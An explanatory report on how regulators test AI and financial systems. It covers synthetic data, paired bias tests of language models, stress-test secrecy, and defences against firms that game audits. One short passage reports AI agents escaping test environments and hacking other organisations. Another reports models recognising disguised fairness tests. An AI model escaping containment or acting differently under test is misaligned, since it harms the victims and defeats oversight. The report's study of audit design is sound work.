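| ε = 100 | 2.7 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| None | 3.2 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The effect of stronger privacy on error is clearest in the separate models. Tightening ε from 100 to 1 raised the error from 1.4 to 2.6 for white men and from 2.9 to 8.1 for black men. The results for women were similar.

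With one model for everyone, the error for black men was about three to four times as high at every setting, including no privacy, so privacy noise can't be the main cause there. A model of limited size mostly fits the majority, and Andrey and colleagues found in artificial data that AIM can also stop too early when ε is large. A regulator that loosened the privacy limit to preserve rare patterns might gain nothing unless it also modelled the rare group separately.

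The smaller group in this experiment had about 45,000 members, so a typology that involves a few hundred accounts would probably lose much more. The data can still be useful for some purposes despite errors in the counts. Programs trained on AIM's data at ε = 1 to predict income scored only 1.2 points lower (on a scale of 100) for white men and 2.0 points lower for black men than programs trained on real data.

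Other experiments suggest how much a privacy guarantee degrades synthetic data overall. In *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026), programs trained on synthetic data and tested on real data scored 0.78 without privacy, 0.69 at ε = 4 and 0.54 at ε = 0.5. In *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026) redesigned CTGAN to close leaks like the ones Stadler and colleagues had found. On census data, the redesign alone lowered the similarity between real and synthetic columns from 0.86 to 0.76, and noise at ε = 1 lowered it only to 0.71. Some of the loss from a valid guarantee therefore remains however large ε is.

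### Adding the crime afterwards

A test of crime detection doesn't need the generator to preserve crime. A regulator can generate synthetic data on ordinary customers under a strict privacy limit and have experts add the laundering schemes by hand. *Private Synthetic Data Generation in Bounded Memory* (2024) explains that altering the output of a differentially private method can't weaken its guarantee, so adding the schemes doesn't reduce privacy as long as the experts don't go back to the real data.

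Planting the schemes after AIM has run is better than planting them beforehand, because AIM obscures invented launderers along with real customers, even though the invented ones have no privacy to protect. The FCA's team planted some schemes before and some after.

However, adding schemes afterwards restores only the criminals. The generator may also have lost rare but honest customers, such as a market trader who banks a lot of cash, and the test can't measure false alerts accurately without them. Suppose that 2% of honest customers are unusual, and that a system flags 40% of them but only 0.2% of the rest, or about 1% of honest customers overall. If the generator loses half of the unusual ones, the measured rate falls to about 0.6%, and a bank with a million customers would underestimate its false alerts by about 4,000.

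Noise can also cause the opposite error. It can turn a real count of 0 into 15, which fills the data with customers whose combinations of features never occur in the real records, and a good system may well flag them. Nobody can tell from the synthetic data alone which effect is larger. The bank that supplied the records could find out by running the same system on the real and synthetic customers. It could then publish only the two false alert rates, with a little noise added if necessary.

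If experts base a scheme on a real investigation, the privacy guarantee doesn't protect the people in the case file, because it covers only the records that went through the generator. The experts would have to change the amounts, dates and connections enough that nobody involved could recognise the case, and every change makes the scheme a little less like the real one.

### When synthetic data counts as personal data

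Synthetic data isn't automatically anonymous, according to the ICO's guidance page *Synthetic data*. Its status depends on whether someone could use it to infer the personal information the model was built from. Organisations have to consider whether people are identifiable and what an attacker would learn about them. The ICO names membership inference as one of the risks and suggests either removing outliers or using differential privacy.

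The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the ICO considers data anonymous when the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote", even if it is not zero, and places identifiability on a spectrum. In *New ICO guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, the law firm Taylor Wessing points out that under the ICO's March 2025 guidance, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone. A bank that still holds the original records could therefore be in a different legal position from a firm that receives only the synthetic ones.

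The ICO accepts that an organisation may add less noise to data it keeps in a secure setting than to data it releases publicly. The FCA restricted its dataset to firms in the sprint, under contract and strict controls, so it could probably justify a looser privacy limit than a public release would need. If it later widens access, as it is considering, it may have to regenerate the data with more noise and lose more of the rare patterns.

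The ICO also warns that some projects won't achieve an acceptable balance between usefulness and protection, such as one that needs to capture outliers for fraud detection.

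## Tests with fictitious people, accounts and conversations

Testers who invent people, instead of making a statistical copy of real customers, avoid the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. They can do this for many AI systems outside crime detection, but there is no official list of right answers for those systems. Nobody can say for certain that a particular applicant deserved a job interview, or that a chatbot gave a customer the best possible advice. Testers therefore usually compare the system's answers with one another.

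### Pairs that differ in one trait

In paired testing, the tester invents two applicants who are alike except in one trait, such as race, and submits an application for each. The tester doesn't need to know whether either should succeed. If the system always gives the same answer to the same application, any difference in outcome must come from the trait, and testing many pairs shows whether the differences favour one group.

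Economists first used the method on human employers. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a gap in callback rates of 1.6 percentage points.

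In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a candidate a telephone interview. They invented four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name.

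Only pairs with different answers affect the result. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate got a "yes", c the number in which only the black-named one did, and n the number of all pairs. Then

race gap = (b − c) ÷ n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, a gap of 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, in favour of white names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured black names by a statistically significant 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four models showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points.

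The gap alone doesn't show how often names change a model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of black names, gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs. By the formula, it answered "yes" for only the black-named candidate in about 2,180 pairs and for only the white-named one in about 1,460. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in 2% of pairs. A gap of zero could mean that names never change a model's answers, or that they often do but equally in both directions, so a regulator should ask for b and c as well as the gap.

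These results come from tests that used one short set of instructions, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models received the employer, job title, place and date, but no list of job requirements. A company's screening software would normally supply that list, and clear requirements might reduce the effect of a name. The evidence for the reversal since 2023 also includes only one model from that year.

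A paired test also can't show whether the system works well, since software that rejected every applicant would pass. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds a useful control, a version of each résumé with no name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a man's or a woman's name than when it had none. Comparing only the men's and women's scores would not have revealed this, because both moved in the same direction.

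### How the design of the test affects the verdict

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models and found no racial gap that remained significant after statistical correction in any of 36 planned comparisons. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, with 12 basic applications in each field and 40 names. The models rated applicants one at a time, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. In the yes-or-no decisions on job candidates, acceptance rates for black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, within the margin of error.

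This doesn't contradict the earlier study outright. The two studies share only one model, and Vohra and Ravikiran averaged their results across all five models they tested. They also found that the models rated black-named applicants 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, the same direction Gao and colleagues had found.

A test may find no bias because it is too weak to detect it, so Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their results to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller one included zero. Their test would therefore have detected a large bias in those rankings but might have missed a small one. Any regulator that intends to report "no bias found" should run the same check.

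Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect comparable to or larger than that of race or any other demographic trait. Even researchers who specialise in such tests can break the pairing without noticing. In another part of the experiment, a change of wording seemed to lower the scores of black-named applicants by 0.32 points, but those applicants happened to have weaker applications. When the researchers compared applications of similar strength, the difference fell to 0.01.

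Names are only one way to signal a group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. Both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal. A regulator that tested with names alone therefore could not assume that its findings would hold for other signals of the same group.

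### A fixed population of hypothetical borrowers

A paired test can't detect when a lender's software isn't given applicants' race but charges more for something that varies with race, because both applicants in the pair would get the same price. Gillis and Spiess (2019) proposed a test for this case in *Big Data and Discrimination*, which they call "discrimination stress testing" after the stress tests that regulators set for banks. Gillis (2022) develops the test, which has three stages, in *The Input Fallacy*. The lender builds its pricing model, the regulator runs it on a set of hypothetical borrowers, and the regulator then decides whether price differences between groups amount to discrimination.

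The regulator can run this test before anyone takes out a loan. Using the same hypothetical borrowers for every lender makes the results comparable, as a shared file of test names does for banks. The regulator also knows each hypothetical borrower's race, whereas American lenders outside the mortgage market don't have to collect that information from real borrowers.

Gillis and Spiess demonstrated the idea on 1990 mortgage applications from the Boston area, with simulated defaults. They trained a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, to predict default from about 50 characteristics of 2,000 borrowers. Removing race from the inputs hardly changed the differences in predicted risk between racial groups. Also removing the ten characteristics most correlated with race reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

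They then applied one prediction rule to two populations. Predicted risks were very similar across racial groups in the more rural areas around Boston, but quite different in Suffolk County, which is more urban. A regulator using the rural population might have cleared the lender, while one using the Suffolk population might have opened an investigation. This shows that the choice of population can change the verdict, but because the defaults are simulated, it doesn't show how often that would happen.

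An invented example makes the reason clear. Suppose a lender charges 5% interest to borrowers whose debts are below 40% of their income and 6% to everyone else, and the regulator tolerates a gap of 0.10 percentage points between groups:

| Test population | Group A with high debts | Group B with high debts | Average rate, A | Average rate, B | Gap in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
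| Rural | 20% | 25% | 5.20% | 5.25% | 0.05 | Pass |
| Urban | 20% | 50% | 5.20% | 5.50% | 0.30 | Fail |

This is another effect of the mix of cases, and no population is neutral. Gillis and Spiess suggest choosing the population to suit the purpose, for example the communities where the lender operates, or people whose characteristics are closely tied to race.

The verdict depends at least as much on whom the regulator treats as "similarly situated", the legal term for people who should get the same treatment. If debt is a legitimate reason to charge more, the regulator should compare only borrowers with similar debts, and the gap in both rows falls to zero. Gillis stresses that this is a judgement about fairness that data can't settle. If every characteristic that predicts default counted as legitimate, no lender could fail the test. But American law forbids lenders to use some characteristics,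 such as marital status, even when they predict default.

Gillis also suggests comparing a new model with a baseline, such as traditional credit pricing, to see whether it widens or narrows the gaps. This avoids holding software to a harsher standard than the practices it replaces, though she warns that the old practices would become too low a standard over time. In 2019, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, reported such a comparison for Upstart, an online lender. But Upstart ran the analysis itself, so this was not a regulator-built test.

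The proposal is hard to put into practice because the regulator's borrowers need a value for every input the lender uses. Gillis's examples of newer inputs include the type of phone a borrower owns and the time they take to fill in a form, and old mortgage files contain neither. The regulator would have to invent the values, and its guess about how phone types vary with race would partly decide the result. It could ask the lender for real figures, but then the test would be less independent. The test also can't reveal whether a lender avoids certain neighbourhoods, because it doesn't cover who gets the chance to apply.

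Still, the regulator can see the model's prices without understanding the model. This is an advantage for a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a complex algorithm, like the one in the theoretical model in *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021).

### Tests by Dutch and Australian regulators

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) tested chatbots with invented voters before the general election of October 2025. According to Euronews (2025), it wrote 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat for voting advice on each profile. The test had a rough answer key, since a chatbot given a profile built to match one party's positions should recommend that party.

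The chatbots named one of two parties, the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, as the best match in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot the figure was over 80% (University of Amsterdam, 2025). If there were 15 parties with equal numbers of profiles, a perfect adviser would have named those two in about 13% of cases. Four other parties hardly appeared even when a profile matched them exactly (DutchNews.nl, 2025). The AP did not accuse the companies of deliberate bias. It attributed the faults to the way chatbots work, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. The four companies don't appear to have published a reply.

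An imbalance this large probably doesn't depend on the details of the profiles. But the 56% doesn't estimate how often real voters hear those two names, because few people give a chatbot a complete list of their political positions, and someone who mentions only rents and immigration may get different advice.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, examined Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. Roblox had made nine safety commitments in September 2025, including making under-16s' accounts private by default. In February 2026, eSafety announced in *Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming* that it would directly test whether the commitments worked.

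The August results showed that adult strangers could still send connection requests to children, and that anyone on the platform could see details such as a child's account name, avatar and interests, according to Ars Technica's *Roblox must make changes after failing to block adults creeping on kids* (2026). Engadget's *Roblox vows to make changes* reports that Roblox told the regulator it believed it was meeting its legal obligations, but agreed to additional safety measures.

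Sending a request requires an account, so the testers presumably posed as an adult on at least one account and as a child on another. eSafety doesn't appear to have published how many accounts it used or how it set them up. The omission hardly matters for this finding, because one request that gets through proves the gap exists, but it would matter a great deal if eSafety had reported a rate, such as the share of children whom strangers can reach.

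Regulators often use other methods. The UK's Ofcom drew on a survey of children for its 2026 findings about the content that TikTok and YouTube recommend to them. According to LBC, Ofcom concluded that personalised feeds are the main way children come across harmful content, while both companies maintained that their feeds were already safe. For AI companions (chatbots designed as friends or partners), eSafety sent legally enforceable questions to four providers, including Character.AI, and published summaries of the answers in *Responses to transparency notices*. These answers describe the safeguards a company says it has, but somebody has to hold a conversation with a chatbot to find out how it responds to a distressed 13-year-old.

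### Scripted and simulated customers

The simplest way to test how a chatbot handles a conversation is to write the customer's messages in advance. Every firm's chatbot then gets the same words, which makes the results easy to compare. But a script fails as soon as the chatbot asks something the author didn't expect. If the second scripted message is "Yes, the joint account" and the chatbot has just asked for a date of birth, the rest of the conversation tests nothing useful. The author can add branches for different replies, but their number grows quickly with each exchange.

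A language model can play the customer instead. The tester gives it a goal and some facts, for example that the customer has lost their job and can't pay next month's loan instalment, and tells it to mention the job loss only if asked. The simulated customer can respond to whatever the chatbot says. This is closer to real use, but two chatbots no longer face identical conversations, and the simulated customer may not follow its instructions, for example by mentioning the job loss unprompted. The tester has to check the customer's side of the transcript before attributing a failure to the chatbot.

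Simulated customers may also be too easy to serve, just as the overly specific questions that van Elburg and colleagues generated with GPT-4o were too easy to answer. A simulated customer who writes clear sentences and patiently answers every question could hide a chatbot's weaknesses. A regulator could compare the simulated messages with a sample of real ones on length, spelling and the number of facts in the opening message.

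Paired testing also works for conversations, using two simulated customers who differ in one trait. A chatbot may answer the same message differently on different days, so the tester needs to measure how often the outcome changes by chance, using pairs of identical customers. If 6% of identical pairs get different outcomes and 7% of pairs that differ only in name do, there is little to investigate.

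#### Scoring the answers

An AI agent, meaning a system that acts as well as talks, is often easier to score than a chatbot. If a customer asked for a £40 refund, the tester can check the test database to see whether £40 went to the right account, whatever the agent wrote. Scoring a chatbot's advice takes judgement, but the tester can reduce disagreement by replacing "Was the answer helpful?" with narrower questions, such as whether the chatbot mentioned that the customer can ask to postpone a payment.

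The form of the question can greatly change the result. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models about the purpose of some of the hiring, lending and triage requests the models had just handled. Given a list of options, the models labelled 70% of the disguised fairness tests as fairness tests, but they also gave that label to 74% of similar requests that contained no racial comparison. When the models answered in their own words, the figure for the disguised tests was 2%. The researchers sorted these answers by keywords and did not validate the sorting rule, so the 2% is also uncertain. A regulator would mislead readers if it published either figure without the question used to obtain it.

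Human graders are slow, so testers often have another language model do the marking. Its mistakes can swamp the result when bad answers are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations contain harmful advice, and the marking model catches 90% of them but also flags 8% of the good ones. It will flag 45 + 76 = 121 conversations, and the failure rate will look like 12.1% instead of 5%. If human graders have measured both error rates on a sample, the tester can correct for them:

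true rate = (share flagged − false flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false flag rate)

Here the corrected failure rate is (0.121 − 0.08) ÷ (0.90 − 0.08), or 5%. Each firm needs its own correction. If a second chatbot's longer answers lead the marking model to flag 12% of the good ones, the apparent failure rate rises to 15.9% although the chatbot is no worse. Planting answers with known faults is an easy way to check the marking, as planting disparities was for the hiring tests.

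### The European Commission's unused power

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The nearest it has come is an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents escaped test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December or January.

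The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a conference that the requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). They concern the companies' own tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute how far the Act reaches. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. If the exemption applies, the Commission might be able to test the models these companies sell but not the internal systems that caused the incidents.

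### The history that real accounts carry

A test account is usually new and lacks the years of behaviour recorded in a real one. This matters most for systems that adapt to the user. A recommendation system has almost no data on a child's account opened that morning, so a feed free of harmful content on the first day is weak evidence of what the feed would contain after three months of late-night viewing. A bank's chatbot may also treat an invented customer with no past payments differently from one who has missed two instalments.

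New accounts also go through different checks from old ones. After Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media, eSafety published survey findings showing that, three months into the new rules, most under-16s who already had accounts had kept them or opened new ones. A tester who posed as a 12-year-old and tried to sign up would have tested only the sign-up checks, and might have given a good score to a platform that had left children's existing accounts open.

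When two invented résumés differ only in the name, they leave out other differences that tend to exist between groups, such as writing style. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other work in which the prose of résumés revealed the applicant's group even after researchers had removed identifying details. A model could therefore pass a test that varies only names and still treat real applicants unequally.

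Testers can give an account a history by running it for weeks with a set pattern of viewing or spending. Two such accounts with the same behaviour but different stated ages would show whether a platform protects the younger user. The results cover only the behaviour the testers chose, however, so an account used only to watch football does not show what the feed offers a child who searches for diets.

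Another option is to change one detail in real records. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gives language models real American mortgage applications and changes only the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, without stating the applicant's race. It then compares the models' decisions and reasons for refusal, with the real lenders' reasons as a benchmark. Each application keeps its natural combination of income, debt and loan size, which an invented borrower may not have. A regulator could do the same with a lender's own files, but would then be handling real people's records again.

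## Whether the regulator should keep the test secret

A firm that knows a regulator's test in advance may fix its system or only the system's answers to the test. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to fix only the answers, but it leaves honest firms unsure what the regulator expects. Economists have studied this choice for bank stress tests, in which a supervisor estimates how much capital each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession.

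### A game between a bank and its regulator

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, describe a bank that can hold a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only its model's estimate, which is sometimes wrong. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits from it only if its crisis value is high enough. The bank is certain to pass the test if it holds the safe asset, but if it holds the risky one, it passes only if the model's estimate reaches a pass mark. If it fails, it has to switch to the safe asset and bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

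If the bank knows the estimate beforehand, it takes the risky asset whenever the estimate is a pass, even if it knows that the asset is bad. Leitner and Williams call this gaming. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to consider the risk of failing. Let p be its chance of passing with the risky asset, u its gain if it passes and c its cost if it fails. It takes the risky asset only if

p × u − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0

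Suppose that u is 1 and c is 2, so that the bank wants at least a two-thirds chance of passing. In this invented example, the model can tell sound assets from bad ones, but not reliably:

| Regulator's policy | Chance that a sound asset passes | Chance that a bad asset passes | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate disclosed | 60% | 20% | Takes either asset whenever it would pass |
| Estimate secret, same pass mark | 60% | 20% | Takes neither |
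| Estimate secret, lower pass mark | 75% | 35% | Takes only the sound asset |

Secrecy alone makes this bank too cautious, but the regulator can correct that by lowering the pass mark. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

Without that freedom, disclosure can be better. If the law fixed the pass mark at the level in the first two rows, the bank would never hold the sound asset under secrecy. Disclosure would let it do so 60% of the time, but would also lead to some bad investments. One pass mark may also have to apply to banks with very different failure costs. At the lower mark in the table, a bank with a failure cost of 0.1 would take either asset, because it needs only a 9% chance of passing. A bank with a failure cost of 9 needs a 90% chance and would take neither.

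A regulator can also disclose part of what it knows, such as whether the estimate is above a high cutoff. A bank told "above" will take even a bad asset, but a bank told "below" will be more careful than under complete secrecy. According to the published version, Leitner and Williams (2023), some disclosure may be best if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly.

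In sanctions screening, an overcautious bank doesn't know which misspellings to expect, so it loosens its threshold far more than its customers require and gives its staff too many false alerts. By the same reasoning, the regulator should keep the cases secret and make the pass mark more lenient. It can also publish the rule, such as a minimum of 80% for transliterated names, and hide only the names. This is harder to do in a stress test, where the model is itself the rule that decides a bank's capital.

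### The Federal Reserve opens its stress tests

The Federal Reserve, which runs the American stress tests, has moved towards disclosure. Until 2018 it gave only a broad description of its models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In 2019 it began to publish more about some equations and to show how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios. Industry groups sued in 2024, complaining that opaque models gave volatile results (Hintze 2026).

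In October 2025 the Fed made two proposals, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) summarised. One would let the public comment on its scenarios every year and on material changes to its models. The other asked for comments on the scenarios for 2026. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios "substantially similar" to the proposed ones, so banks had seen most of that part of the test more than three months earlier. It also froze until 2027 the capital requirements that depend on the test, so that it could consider comments on the models.

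The banks' combined capital then fell by less than in any test since a reform in 2020, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. The early disclosure may explain this, but so could milder scenarios, revised models or stronger banks. The banks also had less to gain than usual from gaming the test, because their requirements were frozen.

The Fed's board made the reforms final on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They include averaging each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028. The Fed expects the yearly swings in capital requirements to fall by about half (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news article). Arithmetic gives the same figure if results in different years are unrelated, because a two-year average would then typically change half as much from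 one year to the next as a single result does. But averaging also means that a bank that suddenly gets worse shows only half of the drop in its first year. That would make it a poor fit for a screening test, because a supervisor needs to see the whole drop at once if, for example, a bank's software stops loading a sanctions list.

Supporters of disclosure cite fairness, planning and accountability. A secret model can impose a cost that a bank could neither foresee nor challenge. Banking associations quoted by 鲍 say openness makes the test more accurate and lets banks plan their capital more prudently. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that confidentiality prevents outsiders from verifying the model. Such checks are equally important for tests of AI systems, because an error in the regulator's answer key affects every firm that takes the test.

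The main argument against disclosure is that banks would game the test. Leitner and Williams quote a 2016 speech by Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, who warned that banks would "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test". Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the reforms, said they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop basing capital requirements on stress tests, which he calls an increasingly hollow exercise, and to use them as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. That would remove much of the reason to game the test, but it would also remove the automatic consequence that makes banks take it seriously.

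Critics also worry that banks planning around the same public model may buy the same assets, so that one shock hurts them all. Leitner and Williams suggest that even publishing hypothetical portfolios could have this effect, because banks would copy them. In sanctions screening, every bank might tune its software to the same published alterations. Today, a sanctioned person whom one bank misses may still set off an alert at the next. If every bank's software missed the same alterations, that person could open an account at any of them.

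### How scores give a hidden test away

A bank runs the test file on its own computers, so a file of names stops being secret on the day of the test. Most of the right answers are also obvious, because the names come from a public list. A test of transaction monitoring can stay useful for longer, because the bank sees the payments but not which accounts the experts designed to be criminal. The regulator can mark several attempts without showing the answer key, although each score reveals a little of it.

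Suppose a test has 1,000 accounts, each either criminal or legitimate, and a firm learns its score each time it submits answers. The firm could submit many sheets of random guesses. Some would score slightly above 50% by luck, and others slightly below. If the firm reversed every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and then took a majority vote across all the sheets for each account, it would get about 60% of the accounts right with 100 sheets and about 69% with 400. It would have learned nothing about money laundering and would still score about 50% on new accounts.

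No supervisor would allow 400 attempts, but ordinary software development can have a similar effect. A vendor tries a change and keeps it if the score rises, and after many rounds some of the changes it has kept will have raised the score only by chance. If thirty banks use its product and share their results with the vendor, it gets thirty scores in a single round. A regulator should therefore count attempts by product as well as by bank.

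Blum and Hardt, who described this kind of attack in *The Ladder* (2015), also proposed a remedy. Under their Ladder mechanism, the tester reports a new score only if it beats the best reported one by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the tester repeats the old score. With a margin of five percentage points, five attempts might look like this:

| Attempt | Score on the hidden cases | Score the firm receives |
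|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 73.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.8% | 70% |
| 4 | 76.4% | 75% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 75% |

The firm can't tell that its second attempt was better than its third, so it can't pick up small lucky gains. The guessing attack also fails, because a sheet of random answers would reach 55% less than once in a thousand tries. But small real improvements go unreported too, and the fifth attempt may have been one. The mathematical guarantee is also weak for small tests. The possible error in the best reported score grows very slowly with the number of attempts, but it shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about eight times as many cases.

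The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015, combines a hidden set of cases with a practice set that the firm may study. The tester scores the firm's system on both. Suppose the tester allows a five-point gap between the scores, and the system gets 90% on the practice cases and 88% on the hidden ones. The tester returns the practice score, 90%, so the firm learns only that the two roughly agree. If a later version gets 96% and 87%, the firm has probably tuned it to the practice cases, and the tester returns 87% with a little random noise. After a fixed number of such corrections, the tester retires the hidden set. Adding noise, a technique from differential privacy, stops a series of scores from revealing one test case.

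Neither method hides how the regulator's program generates the cases. A firm can learn from the practice data how the program builds circular payments, and then do well on every hidden set without detecting real launderers any better. The same thing can happen when a model is trained and tested on data from one generator.

### Defences against a company that recognises the test

The methods above assume that the firm submits the system it really uses. Research on fairness audits considers a company that recognises the auditor's questions and answers them differently from its customers' requests. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) states formally that answers alone cannot expose such a company, because an honest one could have given the same answers.

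Choosing better questions is not enough either. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) considered a company that answers an audit honestly and later changes its model, keeping only its answers to the audited questions the same. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions limits such changes better than picking them at random.

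Very little cheating may be needed. Suppose an auditor compares acceptance rates in two groups of 200 applicants, and the gap between them is one percentage point above what the auditor tolerates. The company must change at least

(gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group

answers, or 0.01 × 200 = 2 of the 400. This example comes from Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. The auditor therefore needs information that the company doesn't control.

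#### Prior knowledge of plausible answers

One source of such information is a private set of cases with known right answers. An honest company's system should get most of them right, while a company that alters its answers to look fair will usually get more wrong. The auditor accuses any company whose errors exceed a limit. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, assume that an honest company always stays within the limit and that nobody has told the company what the auditor knows. A company that does know can always find answers that look both fair and accurate.

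They tried the method on American employment records and photographs of celebrities, using 100 to 5,000 questions. They set the limit at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained. When the task was to recognise whether a person was smiling, the unfairness a company could hide fell to zero as the number of questions grew. In the other three settings, a company could still hide some unfairness even with many questions. The defence works better for easy tasks because good systems agree on the answers, which lets the auditor set a tight limit.

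Recognising a misspelt name is often an easy task in this sense, but the defence would do little for sanctions screening. It can expose a company that fakes fairness because the company gives some wrong answers, whereas a bank that fakes good screening gives more right answers than its live system would. Comparing the bank's answers with the answer key would only confirm its high score.

#### A second source of data

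A more useful check for a bank is to compare what the auditor receives with what customers receive. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues designed such a comparison for records that don't match perfectly. For example, an auditor may have to guess applicants' sex from their first names. Even an honest company will then show some mismatches, so the auditor suspects manipulation only if there are significantly more than usual.

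In a simulation by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, a company's model gave women a favourable result only 24% as often as men, when the rule required at least 80%. To appear compliant, the company turned about a third of women's unfavourable results into favourable ones. Guesses of sex from names were correct 94.2% of the time. They report a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation when 127 of the 750 questions allowed were used for cross-checks, and 100% with about 340 cross-checks. Their formula for this chance gives almost 100% with 127, and they don't explain the difference, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many cross-checks an auditor needs.

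The auditor has to learn the normal rate of mismatches from an independent source, such as a census. If the company supplies the rate, it can overstate it enough to hide its own changes. The company must also be unable to tell which of its users is the auditor.

A supervisor could adapt this to sanctions screening by using the live system's log of alerts. It would pick perhaps 200 real customers, some who had set off an alert and some who hadn't, and have the bank run them through the test environment along with the constructed names. If the test copy flagged customers whom the live system had passed, the two would probably have different settings or lists. The records would not have to leave the bank, but the supervisor would have to verify that the log was genuine and choose recent alerts, because an update to the sanctions lists could also cause mismatches.

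#### Questions hidden among other questions

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues' protocol prevents the company from knowing which of its answers the auditor reads. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases.
2. The company runs its system on all of them and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks some of the cases at random and retrieves only those answers. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching entries from a database without revealing to its owner which ones.

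The auditor also includes a few check questions, for which it already knows what the company tells real users. If the company has changed m of n answers, and each of k check questions has a chance q of going unrecognised, the auditor catches at least one change with probability

1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)ᵏ

The table shows Godinot and colleagues' results for a company that needs to hide half of the gap between two groups, when the auditor has 50 check questions and q is 0.8. The company knows which questions count in an open test, but in a hidden test it has to answer twice as many questions without knowing which ones count.

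| Data and groups | Answers changed, open test | Answers changed, hidden test | Chance of detection, open | Chance of detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The protocol runs quickly, with each retrieval from a gibibyte of stored answers taking about an eighth of a second. But it had almost no effect on the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases and the gap was tiny, so the company had few answers to change.

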